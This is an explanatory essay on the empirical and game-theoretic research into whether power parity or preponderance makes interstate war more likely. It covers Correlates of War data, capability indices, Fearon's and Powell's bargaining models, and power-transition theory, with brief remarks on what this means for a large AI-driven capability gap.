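# Power parity, preponderance and interstate war: the empirical tests and their bearing on a large AI capability gap

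## The question and the data used to test it

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over whether two states are more likely to go to war when they are about equally strong or when one is far stronger than the other. The answer affects whether a policy meant to prevent war should build up the weaker side or keep the stronger side well ahead. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to settle the question statistically, mostly with data from the Correlates of War project (COW). The project, begun by J. David Singer and Melvin Small, records wars, lesser disputes and the material resources of states back to 1816.

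The old question now also matters for artificial intelligence, which might give one state a very large advantage over the others, or leave an AI system with such an advantage over people. The history of unequal states is one of the few bodies of evidence on what tends to follow. Its usefulness depends on what the counts include, which is less obvious than it seems.

### Two rival claims

Balance-of-power writers hold that equal power between states prevents war. When two states are evenly matched, neither can expect to win easily, so each deters the other. If one state has a preponderance of power (a large capability advantage), no other state can check it, and it will eventually use its strength.

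Preponderance writers hold the opposite view. They argue that a much weaker side will not fight because it would lose, and that the stronger side can get what it wants without a war. In their view, parity, or rough equality, is dangerous because both sides can then believe they would win.

Both schools' predictions depend heavily on how much the strong state demands and how much the weak one will give up, which their slogans don't mention. Preponderance brings war if the strong state always demands more than the weak one can bear to lose, and peace if the weak state always yields in time. The weak state may dislike the terms of that peace. If a government avoids a war by ceding a province under threat, a count of wars will not include the concession.

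The early tests did not settle whether an even distribution of power makes war more or less likely. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, noted that Siverson and Tennefoss had found an even distribution more stable, while Kim and Moul had found it less stable. Siverson and Sullivan (1983), in *The Distribution of Power and the Onset of War*, reviewed studies that seemed to link equal power to war and concluded that the findings depended heavily on research design. For instance, some of the studies included data with no close connection to the theory they were testing.

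### Pairs of states, year by year

Most modern tests use the dyad-year, which is one pair of states (a dyad) observed for one year. France and Germany in 1900 are one dyad-year, and France and Germany in 1901 are another. For each dyad-year, researchers record how unequal the two states were in power and whether they began to fight. They then test whether fighting began more often among equal pairs or unequal ones.

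The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of states, because *n* states form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. In *Appendix A* to a study of parity and conflict, Gibler counts 23 states in the system in 1816 and 193 in 2006, which gives 253 pairs in the first year and 18,528 in the last. A large part of any dataset of pairs therefore comes from recent decades and from small states.

Researchers also have to choose between non-directed and directed dyad-years. A non-directed file has one row for each pair of states each year and records whether the two fought. A directed file has two rows, one with each state as the possible initiator, and records who started the fight. The choice can reverse a result. Williams, in *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter with worked code, ran nearly the same model on both kinds of file for 1816 to 2014. In the directed file, states were more likely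 to start a confrontation the stronger they were relative to their counterpart, which he reads as support for the balance-of-power school. In the non-directed file, more unequal pairs fought less, which favours the preponderance school.

Williams says he does not know why. The two results could both be true, because unequal pairs may fight less often while the stronger state starts most of the fights that do occur. A directed model that fits a single line cannot show both patterns, because it forces the risk of initiation to rise or fall steadily from the weakest initiators to the strongest.

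### What counts as a war, and what counts as a dispute

The Correlates of War (COW) Project defines an interstate war as a war between members of the interstate system. Its *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025) counts a state as a member before 1920 if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions of a certain rank with Britain and France. After 1920, a state had to belong to the League of Nations or the United Nations, or have more than 500,000 people and missions from two major powers.

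To count as an inter-state war, a conflict must also involve sustained combat between organized armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths among combatants within twelve months (Sarkees 2023, *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)*). Both sides must be capable of "effective resistance", which separates wars from massacres. A state counts as a participant if it commits 1,000 troops or suffers 100 battle-related deaths. When a system member fights an independent people or a colony outside the system, COW puts the war in a different category (Sarkees, *The COW Typology of War*). These rules exclude some very one-sided conflicts from the inter-state list.

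Version 4.0 of that list contains only 95 wars, from 1816 to 2007, and experts disagree about a fair number of them. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, reapplied COW's own criteria and found that more than 30 percent of the 95 needed a correction to at least one basic item: whether the war took place, who took part, who started it or how it ended.

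The threshold for a militarized interstate dispute (MID) is much lower than for a war. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers cases from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. A warning backed by troops qualifies, as does a clash that kills a few soldiers. The project grades each dispute on a hostility scale: no militarized action, threat of force, display of force, use of force, and war. Most disputes fall short of war.

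The distinction between the upper two grades depends partly on how incidents are added up, since several uses of force can together bring a dispute to the level of war even if none did alone. The University of Alabama (2023), in its documentation of militarized events, objects that the death toll raises the hostility level even where the actions themselves were no different, and likens this to having separate codes for "a bad seizure and a really bad seizure". The objection is fair, but the threshold is useful because without it a border skirmish and the Korean War would count the same.

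Disputes with many participants must be split into pairs of states before they can go in a dyadic file. The Correlates of War (COW) Project counts about 300 disputes from 1993 to 2001 but more than 500 disputing pairs, and it leaves out pairs that were on opposite sides but never acted against each other. It has no systematic record of incidents before 1993, so for those years a researcher must either assume that all opponents fought one another or consult historical accounts. The project's *COW War Data, 1816–2007* includes a dyadic war file, running to 2010, whose compilers did that research for each war.

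### How COW measures capability

COW's measure of a state's strength is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which combines six quantities: military expenditure, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) sets out the calculation in three steps. Add up each quantity across all states in a given year. Divide each state's figure by that world total to get its share. Then average the state's six shares, giving each the same weight:

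CINC = (expenditure share + personnel share + iron and steel share + energy share + population share + urban population share) / 6

Scores can range from 0, for a state with none of the world's capabilities, to 1, for a state with all of them. The example below uses two invented states, Arden and Belmar, in a year with the following world totals.

| Component | World total | Arden | Belmar | Arden's share | Belmar's share |
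|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military expenditure ($ billion) | 2,000 | 120 | 6 | 0.060 | 0.003 |
| Military personnel (thousands) | 20,000 | 800 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| Iron and steel (million tons) | 1,800 | 108 | 3.6 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| Energy (million coal-ton equivalents) | 20,000 | 1,200 | 80 | 0.060 | 0.004 |
| Total population (millions) | 8,000 | 240 | 48 | 0.030 | 0.006 |
| Urban population (millions) | 3,000 | 150 | 12 | 0.050 | 0.004 |

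Arden's shares add up to 0.300, so its CINC score is 0.050, or 5 percent of the world's capabilities. Belmar's add up to 0.024, for a score of 0.004.

If a figure is missing, COW averages the remaining shares. If Belmar kept its military budget secret, its score would be 0.021 divided by 5, or 0.0042. It would look slightly stronger because the average would leave out its second-weakest component. Gibler finds that military expenditure is missing in about 14 percent of state-years from 1816 to 2001.

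There are two usual ways to compare a pair. The capability ratio is the stronger side's score divided by the weaker side's, here 0.050 / 0.004 = 12.5. The stronger side's share is its score divided by the pair's total, here 0.050 / 0.054 = 0.93. A ratio of *r* corresponds to a share of *r*/(*r* + 1).

| Capability ratio | Stronger side's share |
|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.50 |
| 2:1 | 0.67 |
| 10:1 | 0.91 |
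| 100:1 | 0.99 |
| 1,000:1 | 0.999 |

The two measures contain the same information but behave very differently in a statistical model. The share runs only from 0.5 to 1, and the move from equality to ten to one covers four-fifths of that range. All larger advantages fall within the last tenth of a point, so a hundredfold advantage looks almost the same as a thousandfold one in a model that uses the share. With the raw ratio, a few enormous values can dominate the estimate. When Gibler swapped the share for the raw ratio in his models of dispute onset, preponderance was associated with *more* conflict. He attributes this to outliers, and the association disappeared once he controlled for small island states. Williams uses the logarithm of the ratio, so every tenfold increase counts as an equal step.

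The data include some very large ratios. China entered the system in 1860 with a score of 0.174, while many states that joined after 1960 had scores below 0.0005. A state with China's 1860 score would outweigh any of these by more than 300 to one. But such pairs often consist of a very powerful state and a distant microstate with no quarrel between them.

The Correlates of War Project (COW) announced the current version of its capability data, *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, in June 2026. It extends the series to 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which the war and dispute lists do not reach. Most published tests used earlier versions. COW's compilers say they set out to capture the generally agreed components of national strength rather than to build the best predictor of who wins, and CINC predicts winners poorly.

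### Why war is so rare in these data

Gibler's main models of disputes contain 650,557 dyad-years. COW lists 95 wars, so if each is counted as one opening pair, war breaks out about once in every 6,800 dyad-years. The true rate is somewhat higher because big wars involve many pairs. Most of the dyad-years describe pairs such as Bolivia and Nepal, which have had little occasion to fight and no practical means of doing so. Of the 21,275 pairs that Gibler counts between 1816 and 2001, only 399, fewer than one in fifty, share a land border. Most pairs also lack a large, powerful country. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, argues that larger and more powerful countries have both better means and stronger incentives to fight.

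Because war is rare, a condition that halves its risk may lower the absolute risk for a typical pair of states by less than one in ten thousand. In Williams's directed model, a state ten times as strong as its counterpart has about 21 percent higher odds of starting a confrontation than an equal would, while contiguity multiplies the odds by about 23. Williams calls the practical effect of the power ratio negligible, and for an average pair it is. But the same proportional effect could matter a good deal for two neighbours with an active territorial dispute, because their starting risk is far higher.

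Because wars are rare, a few coding decisions can also change a result about them. This is one reason many researchers instead study disputes, which are far more common. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* proposes dropping 373 disputes that did not meet COW's own rules, almost 15 percent of the total, which implies a full list of around 2,500. The larger sample has errors too, and a finding about disputes may not hold for wars.

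### Three outcomes that studies often mix

The start of a dispute, the escalation of a dispute to war and the start of a war are separate events, and it is easy to mistake a study of one for a study of another. Leaving aside disputes that take more than a year to escalate, the chance that a pair of states goes to war in a given year is the chance that it has a dispute multiplied by the chance that the dispute becomes a war.

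The effect a study finds can depend on which outcome it measures, as an invented example shows. Suppose that equal pairs of states have 600 disputes in 100,000 dyad-years, of which 5 percent become wars, and that unequal pairs have 300 disputes in the same number of dyad-years, of which 10 percent become wars. Each group then has 30 wars. A researcher who studies the start of disputes would correctly find that inequality halves their number. One who studies escalation would also be correct in finding that inequality doubles the chance that a dispute becomes a war, as would one who studies the start of wars and finds no effect.

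Escalation is the hardest of the three to interpret because the disputes in the sample are not a random selection. Most weak states give way to a much stronger one before anybody moves troops. Those that end up in a militarized dispute anyway are unusual. They may have a powerful ally, care a great deal about what is at stake, or have misjudged their opponent. A high rate of escalation among them would be little evidence of how an ordinary weak state responds to a strong one's demand.

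## What formal models predict about relative power and war

Whether a weak state gives way depends on how much the strong state demands, and the strong state knows this when it chooses its demand. Political scientists use game theory to analyze both choices together. They treat war as a failed bargain between two states that want the same thing and can each fight for it, though fighting harms both. Their conclusions about relative power differ, mostly because their models start from different assumptions about what the two sides know and what happens if they don't agree.

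### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on the division it would produce.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a strip of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*. Whoever wins, A loses *a* and B loses *b* from the fighting itself, measured on the same scale as the prize. A therefore expects *p* − *a* from war and prefers any larger share to fighting. B expects 1 − *p* − *b*, so it prefers any deal in which A's share is below *p* + *b*. Every division that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is better for both than war, and these divisions make up the bargaining range.

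Fearon illustrates this with two players who can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31.

The width of the range is (*p* + *b*) − (*p* − *a*) = *a* + *b*, which doesn't depend on the probability of winning. If each side's cost is 0.1, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 when the two are equal and from 0.7 to 0.9 when A has an 80 percent chance of winning. The range gets shorter only at the extremes, because A can't take more than the whole prize. Relative power determines how the prize is divided, but gives the two no reason to fight. If A knows B's costs and can make a single demand, it demands *p* + *b* and B accepts, so the chance of war is zero whether the states are equal or not.

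The model measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, so a state that values the prize very highly has a low *b* even if the war would ruin it.

The result requires leaders who don't like to gamble on defeat, and a prize that the two sides can divide. States can often divide even a prize that seems indivisible, such as a throne, by paying each other or trading one issue against another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Fearon still allowed that an indivisible prize could leave the two sides without a deal that both would accept, but Powell (2006) disputes this.

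### When one side does not know how willing the other is to fight

Bargaining can fail if B knows something that A doesn't. Suppose both agree on *p*, but only B knows B's cost of fighting. A's cost is 0.1, and B's is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.4. A demands a share *x* of the prize, and B either accepts or fights.

B fights if 1 − *p* − *b* is greater than 1 − *x*, which means that its cost is below *x* − *p*. Let *d* stand for *x* − *p*, the amount by which A's demand exceeds its chance of winning. The probability of war is then *d*/0.4, and A's expected payoff is:

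(*d*/0.4)(*p* − 0.1) + (1 − *d*/0.4)(*p* + *d*) = *p* + 0.75*d* − 2.5*d*²

This is largest when *d* is 0.15. A therefore demands *p* + 0.15, and war follows with probability 0.15/0.4, or 0.375. A could avoid this risk by demanding only *p*, but B usually gives in, so A takes the risk for an average gain of less than 0.06.

| A's chance of winning | A's demand | Share left to B | Probability of war |
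|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.375 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.025 |

As A gets stronger, B becomes more willing to accept any particular demand, but A's demand rises by just enough to cancel this, so the chance of war stays the same until *p* reaches 0.85. At that point A is already demanding the whole prize and can't ask for more, so further increases in its strength only make resistance less worthwhile for B. At *p* = 0.95, B has a one in twenty chance of winning, so it fights only if its cost is below 0.05, which is true one time in eight.

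So extreme preponderance brings peace in this model only because the weak side hands over everything. The strong side shows no restraint in any of the last four rows of the table.

The flat part of the result also depends on costs staying the same as power shifts. Below the ceiling, the probability of war is half of (1 − *a*/0.4). If A's advantage brought its cost of war, *a*, close to zero, the probability would approach one half. If *a* were 0.4 or more, A would demand only *p* and B would never fight. In this model, a strong state with low war costs is therefore more likely to end up at war than an equally strong state with high costs, at least until it demands everything.

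B could try to avoid war by telling A how willing it is to fight. Fearon proves that, in this kind of game, an announcement that B can make without sacrifice or risk changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, because an unwilling B would make the same claim. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already written to London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilizing troops is more convincing than talk, but largely because it creates a real risk of war.

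A model with a single round of bargaining also leaves out reputation. A small nation may fight a war it expects to lose so that others will think it hard to subjugate, as Fearon suggests of Finland and the Chechens against Moscow. This would produce some wars at the extreme end of the table, where the model predicts very few.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly chance. In the example above, an outsider who knew B's true cost could predict the war, but if A knew it too, A would adjust its demand and there would be no war. Statistical tests can therefore at most find conditions that make war more or less likely.

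### Disagreement about who would win

In the example, the two states agreed about their relative strength. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon quotes, wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". If such disagreement causes most wars, as Blainey thought, parity may be dangerous after all.

If A puts its chance of winning at *p* and B puts its own at *r*, A won't accept less than *p* − *a* and B won't accept less than *r* − *b*. When these minimums add up to more than 1, no division can satisfy both. With costs of 0.1 each, that happens whenever *p* + *r* is above 1.2. Two evenly matched states that each put their chance of winning at 65 percent therefore can't agree on a division, even though a range of divisions would leave both better off than war.

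Such disagreements should matter most near parity. In a simple illustration, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the pair's total capabilities, and one state overestimates its relative strength by half. If the two are equal, that state puts its chance of winning at 60 percent instead of 50. If it has a tenth of its rival's capabilities, it puts its chance at 13 percent instead of 9, and if it has a hundredth, at 1.5 percent instead of 1. The same proportional mistake therefore eliminates much more of the bargaining range when the states are equal. William Reed based a statistical test on this reasoning in 2003.

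This argument requires the two sides to have different information, because an unpredictable war does not by itself cause disagreement. If both sides know that a war would be a fair coin toss, *p* is 0.5 and the bargaining range is as wide as ever. The argument also requires their mistakes to stay about the same size, proportionally, as the power gap grows. That may not hold, since a weak state that completely misunderstood a new weapon could be wrong by far more than half.

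Fearon also objects that Blainey's explanation isn't about rational leaders. Blainey blamed false optimism on national moods and on the ways governments avoid unwelcome facts. Rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they can disagree only if at least one side knows something the other doesn't and has a reason to hide it.

In 1904, Japan had private information about its chances in a war with Russia and a reason not to reveal it. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought that Russia would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own untested army had improved. It could not have convinced the Russians just by telling them this, and revealing its war plan might have ruined it.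 Russia refused to make serious concessions, and Japan attacked.

Fearon doubts that this happens often. If leaders commonly lacked information about the other side's strength, an opponent's refusal to back down should make them less confident of winning. He knew of no crisis in which leaders clearly lost confidence for this reason, although they very often changed their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight. His evidence is his own knowledge of the diplomatic record, not a systematic count. If he is right, though, most wars that come from hidden information resemble the demand example, where the balance of power makes no difference over most of its range.

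### Power compared with what each side already has

In Fearon's model, state A can take whatever it likes, and state B must then accept the loss or go to war to reverse it. In Powell's 1996 model, two states instead make each other offers about dividing a territory, and a state that rejects an offer keeps what it has unless one of them attacks.

If A holds a share *q* under the existing division, it can credibly threaten war only if its chance of winning, minus its cost of fighting, is greater than *q*. Powell calls a state that can do so dissatisfied, and at most one of the two states can be dissatisfied. If the satisfied state knows the other's cost of fighting, it offers just enough to prevent an attack. If it doesn't, it has to weigh conceding more than necessary against the risk that a smaller offer leads to war.

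Powell calculated the probability of war between two states that each believe the other's cost of fighting could be anything from 0 to 1. When the gap between power (*p*) and holdings (*q*) is at most one half, the probability is |*p* − *q*| − |*p* − *q*|². For larger gaps it stays at one quarter, a maximum that results from the assumed range of costs.

Suppose that A has a 90 percent chance of winning a war but holds only half the territory, so the gap between the two is 0.4. If B's cost of fighting is 0.1, B concedes nothing and faces a 40 percent chance of attack. If B's cost is 0.6, it concedes enough territory to close half the gap and faces a 20 percent chance. Averaged over all of B's possible costs, the probability of war is 24 percent.

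| A's chance of winning | Share A already holds | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.24 |

Equal power is safe if the two states hold equal shares of what they might fight over, and dangerous if one of them holds nearly all of it. A large advantage is safe if the stronger state already has what it could expect to win. Neither traditional school is therefore right in general. By this logic, a state that has dominated its neighbours for a century may be less dangerous than one that became dominant last year, because the older power has had time to obtain most of what its strength could get it.

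Powell's central result, that war is least likely when power matches holdings, holds whatever numbers are used, as long as the states dislike or are indifferent to risk. It also holds if a state loses less by fighting as it gets stronger. But his model has only two states, and their relative power never changes.

Powell also used this claim to suggest why the statistical findings conflict. A study that measures states' power but not their holdings cannot compare the two. Strong states probably hold more already, so the omission would bias the estimated effect of power. Powell had no satisfactory measure of how well the existing division suited each state, and finding one has remained the main difficulty in testing his claim.

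### Military power and political power

In *A Theory of Power Wars*, Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020) reach a similar result in a different way. They separate military power (a side's chance of winning a war) from political power (the share it receives in peacetime under existing institutions). Institutions change slowly except through war, so in the basic model the two sides cannot bargain over the division.

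Both sides know what a war would cost, and this cost varies at random between 0 and 1. In a one-period version, the side with less political than military power attacks when its chance of winning, minus the cost, is greater than its peacetime share. The probability of war therefore equals the gap between that side's chance of winning and its peacetime share. A state with a 90 percent chance of winning and half the benefits attacks with probability 0.4, compared with 0.24 in Powell's model, because the other side cannot offer it a larger share to prevent an attack. War results from this inability to adjust the division peacefully, not from hidden information.

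With a second period added to the model, the first war may be indecisive, in which case it shifts both military and political power towards the winner and the sides can fight again. Even a perfect match between the two kinds of power then does not guarantee peace, because a militarily stronger side may fight to increase its future share. If the first war is always indecisive and moves power by half the largest amount the model's formula allows, a side with 0.8 of both kinds of power starts a war with probability 0.12. The probability is zero at parity. It is about 0.02 for a side with 0.98 of both, because such a side has almost nothing left to gain. The model also predicts longer wars when political power is more unequal than military power and the side with too little political power is militarily stronger.

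Herrera and colleagues compared the idea with data on 325 neighbouring pairs of states from 1960 to 2011. They used a state's share of the pair's troops as a proxy for military power and its share of the pair's GDP as a proxy for political power. A conflict was more likely to begin when the difference between the two shares was larger, with odds ratios of about 8 to 12 depending on the control variables.

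Those figures are so large because they compare a pair with no mismatch to a pair with the largest possible mismatch. In the model without controls, where the estimate is 8.9, a difference of one tenth between the two shares goes with about 24 percent higher odds. The outcome is also the start of a militarized dispute, not a war. GDP is a rough proxy for political power, and a poor state that expects trouble with a neighbour may build a large army first, so the expectation of a dispute could create the mismatch. Herrera and colleagues present the results as illustrative correlations and leave causation to future work.

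In a version of the model where the sides can bargain under threat of force, war does not occur in the last period. It can still occur in the first, because the sides cannot make a binding agreement about how they will use the power that a war would bring.

### Shifting power and promises that cannot bind

This inability to commit to future behavior is called a commitment problem, and it can cause war even if both sides know everything about each other. Fearon uses it to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one before the rising state becomes too strong.

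In his model, A and B divide a prize in every period, and A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ and stay there. Both value a future period at a fraction δ of the one before it. Once A is stronger it will demand more, and B will have to accept. The best A can do to prevent an attack now is to let B have the entire prize for one period. This isn't enough if:

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − δ)²

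Suppose δ is 0.9, so that holding the prize forever is worth ten times as much as holding it for one period. A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 30 to 50 percent, and fighting would set B back by the equivalent of two periods of the whole prize. If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If it waits, it gets at most 1 in the first period. After that, A will leave it a share of 0.3 per period, just enough to keep it from fighting, which adds 2.7. Waiting is therefore worth at most 3.7, so B attacks.

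Both would prefer a permanent deal in which B kept 55 percent of the prize to a war. B would get 5.5, and A would get 4.5, more than the 3 (minus its costs) that it can expect from fighting. But A can't promise to be satisfied with 45 percent once it can get 70. If A's chance of winning were going to rise only from 30 to 34 percent, B would accept a generous offer and wait.

The declining state in Fearon's model fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a future attack. War can happen even though the two sides agree completely about their relative strength, now and in the future, which contradicts Blainey. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power in this way. Fearon doesn't think this fear alone caused the war, but it made them much more willing to risk one.

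Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining fail, and that this mechanism lies behind several apparently different kinds of war. The shift can come from economic growth or from the bargain itself, if what is in dispute is a source of strength, as Czechoslovakia was in the Munich crisis of 1938.

This may explain why some very weak states refuse small demands. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and the Soviet Union invaded. Fearon writes that one of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more. He adds that the logic applies only under restrictive conditions. Even the smallest transfer on offer must change the military odds abruptly, or the two sides could trade land in small steps.

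An advantage for whoever strikes first creates a similar problem. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first and 0.4 if B did, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A will then attack unless it gets at least 0.6 of the prize, and B will attack unless it gets at least 0.5. These shares add up to 1.1, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause war on their own, since the rivals of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks they more likely narrow the range of workable bargains and so make other problems worse.

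In the preventive-war model, the risk of war depends mainly on how far and how fast the odds of victory are about to shift. Parity matters indirectly, because a given proportional gain in strength changes those odds most when the two sides are close. Suppose again that a state's chance of winning equals its share of capabilities. If it grows from half its rival's strength to equality, its chance rises from 33 to 50 percent. If it grows from a hundredth of its rival's strength to a fiftieth, which is also a doubling, its chance rises only from 1 to 2 percent, and the rival has little reason to attack. A sudden leap from inferiority to overwhelming superiority would be far more dangerous than either.

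A rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive attack by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European custom of compensation this way. Under that custom, a power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too. This was possible because rulers could transfer land and the power that came with it.

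## Power-transition theory and studies of the great powers

Bargaining models usually deal with two states, but one of the first large statistical tests, *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965* (Singer, Bremer and Stuckey, 1972), examined all the major powers as a group. *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict* (Lee Ray and Bentley, 2010) describes its hypothesis as being that the distribution of military and industrial capabilities among the major powers would affect how much war they fought.

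### Concentrated power and the amount of war

Singer and his colleagues needed a single number for how unevenly the major powers shared their combined capabilities. They took the standard deviation of the shares and divided it by the largest value it could have with that number of powers. For *N* powers with shares *s*, this works out as:

Concentration = √[(Σ*s*² − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)]

The index is 0 if all the powers are equal and 1 if one of them has everything. Here are some invented distributions among five powers:

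| Shares (percent) | Concentration |
|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 |
| 40, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 0.25 |
| 40, 40, 6.7, 6.7, 6.7 | 0.41 |
| 52.8, 11.8, 11.8, 11.8, 11.8 | 0.41 |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.50 |

The index gives two equally dominant powers the same score as one dominant power with four weak rivals. It therefore can't show whether a leading state and its nearest rival are safer when they are equal, although people often cite the study on that question.

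Researchers measured war in nation-months. One nation-month is one state at war for one month, so a two-year war among three major powers adds up to 72. The researchers measured concentration every five years and compared it with the amount of war in the next five years.

More concentrated power was associated with more war in the nineteenth century, as balance-of-power writers would expect, but with less war in the twentieth.

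Uncertainty is one possible explanation. When several powers are about equally strong, it is hard to predict who will side with whom and who would win. This might make a government cautious or lead it to misjudge its chances, and which effect is stronger could change from one century to the next. But the series has only about 30 five-year periods, or about 15 per century, and the two world wars produced so many nation-months of war that they very strongly affect the results for the later half.

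Twelve years later, Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* separated the frequency of wars from their size. In 34 percent of the years from 1815 to 1965, the two strongest powers held no more than half of all major-power capabilities. 27 percent of the major powers' wars began in those years, slightly fewer than expected by chance. But three-quarters of those wars were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of the wars that began in the other years were small.

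Wars were slightly less frequent but much larger when power was more evenly distributed, and only the difference in size was more than Wayman would expect by chance. That difference shrinks if he moves the cutoff between large and small wars, or between concentrated and dispersed power. A count of nation-months combines frequency with size, which may partly explain why the sign of the relationship is so unstable.

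### From uneven growth to war

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed a different account of great-power war in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. His account, which became known as power-transition theory, concerns the strongest state and its closest rivals.

The theory starts with growth inside states. In the balance-of-power account that Organski criticized, a state can do little to increase its own strength, so it looks for allies. Organski argued that industrialization changes this. A country with a large population and little industry has only potential power. Its power rises quickly as its economy becomes more productive and its government gets better at collecting and using resources, then more slowly once the country is fully developed. Large countries go through this process at different times, so a latecomer can catch up with a state that industrialized earlier.

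The second element is a hierarchy, in which the strongest state and its supporters have established an international order that suits them. A country that becomes powerful later "had no share in the creation of the international order", as Organski wrote in a passage reprinted in *The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler 1981). The established powers give it only a small part of the benefits. It expects to keep growing and doesn't want to remain subordinate.

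A dissatisfied state that is still far behind the dominant state can do little to change the international order. Once it approaches parity, it has a reasonable chance of winning a war and replacing the order with one it prefers. Organski and Kugler therefore expect war to be most likely when the two sides are about equal, and expect the weaker, dissatisfied side to start it.

Writers on the theory usually treat two states as equal when the weaker has at least 80 percent of the stronger one's power. Suppose a challenger has 60 percent of the dominant state's national product and grows by 5 percent a year, while the dominant state grows by 2 percent. The challenger reaches 80 percent after about 10 years and overtakes after about 18. After about 25 years, the former leader falls below 80 percent of the new leader's product. The two are "equal" for about 15 years, so parity alone is of little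 use in predicting when in that period a war would begin.

Faster growth shortens this period, to about 6 years if the challenger grows by 10 percent a year. If parity alone were dangerous, a quick transition would be safer than a slow one, but Fearon's preventive-war model implies that a quick transition is more dangerous.

Under the theory, not every transition should end in war. The United States overtook Britain peacefully, and the theory's explanation is that the United States was broadly satisfied with the order Britain had led. Organski also expected transitions of this kind to end once all states were industrially advanced, because "great and sudden shifts in national power" would then be less likely, as Kim (1992) notes in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*. AI could bring such shifts back if some states adopt it much faster than others.

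This account is unfair to balance-of-power theory in one respect. Moul (1985), in *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939*, points out that Hans Morgenthau and A. J. P. Taylor, two of Organski's sources for that theory, never assumed that the internal sources of a state's power were fixed. Taylor, for example, opened his history of Europe from 1848 to 1918 with figures on population, industry and armies.

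### Twenty cases in The War Ledger

*The War Ledger*, published in 1980, contains the best-known test of the theory. Its main analysis divides the years from 1860 to 1975 into periods of about twenty years. Organski and his co-author Jacek Kugler thought the balance between great powers needed about that long to change substantially. They paired the leading contenders in each period and measured their power by national product. They counted a pair as equal if the weaker state had at least 80 percent of the stronger one's product, and recorded whether one overtook the other.

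They were interested only in major wars. Great powers had to fight on both sides, and the losses had to match or exceed those of earlier wars. The main table holds twenty cases, each of them a pair of contenders in one period:

| Relation between the two contenders | No major war | Major war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

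All four unequal pairs stayed at peace, and so did the six equal pairs in which neither state overtook the other. Of the ten pairs with an overtaking, five fought and five didn't. In this sample, an overtaking was necessary for a major war but not sufficient.

The table is better evidence about overtaking than about parity. None of the six equal pairs without an overtaking went to war, so equality alone does not seem to have been enough to cause war. The table provides very little evidence about preponderance, because only four pairs were unequal. Five of the sixteen equal pairs went to war, and if unequal pairs had faced the same risk, there would still have been about a 22 percent chance that all four avoided war.

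The contrast between pairs with and without an overtaking is stronger. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time if war had nothing to do with overtaking. But if a better estimate of one country's national product moved any one of the five warring pairs out of the bottom row, the figure would rise to about 13 percent, and most researchers would no longer call the result significant.

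Even that calculation wrongly treats the pairs as independent. A world war produces several warring pairs of great powers at once, and the decisions of Britain, Russia and Germany to fight in 1914 were closely connected. Five warring pairs are therefore weaker evidence than five separate wars would be.

The result also depended on which states were included. Organski and Kugler found a significant link between overtaking and war among the contenders but not among the great powers as a whole. They could explain the difference, since the theory is about a struggle for first place and a middling great power has less reason to fight over it. But if overtaking is dangerous only among the top few states, there will always be very few cases to study.

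### Retests on other states and centuries

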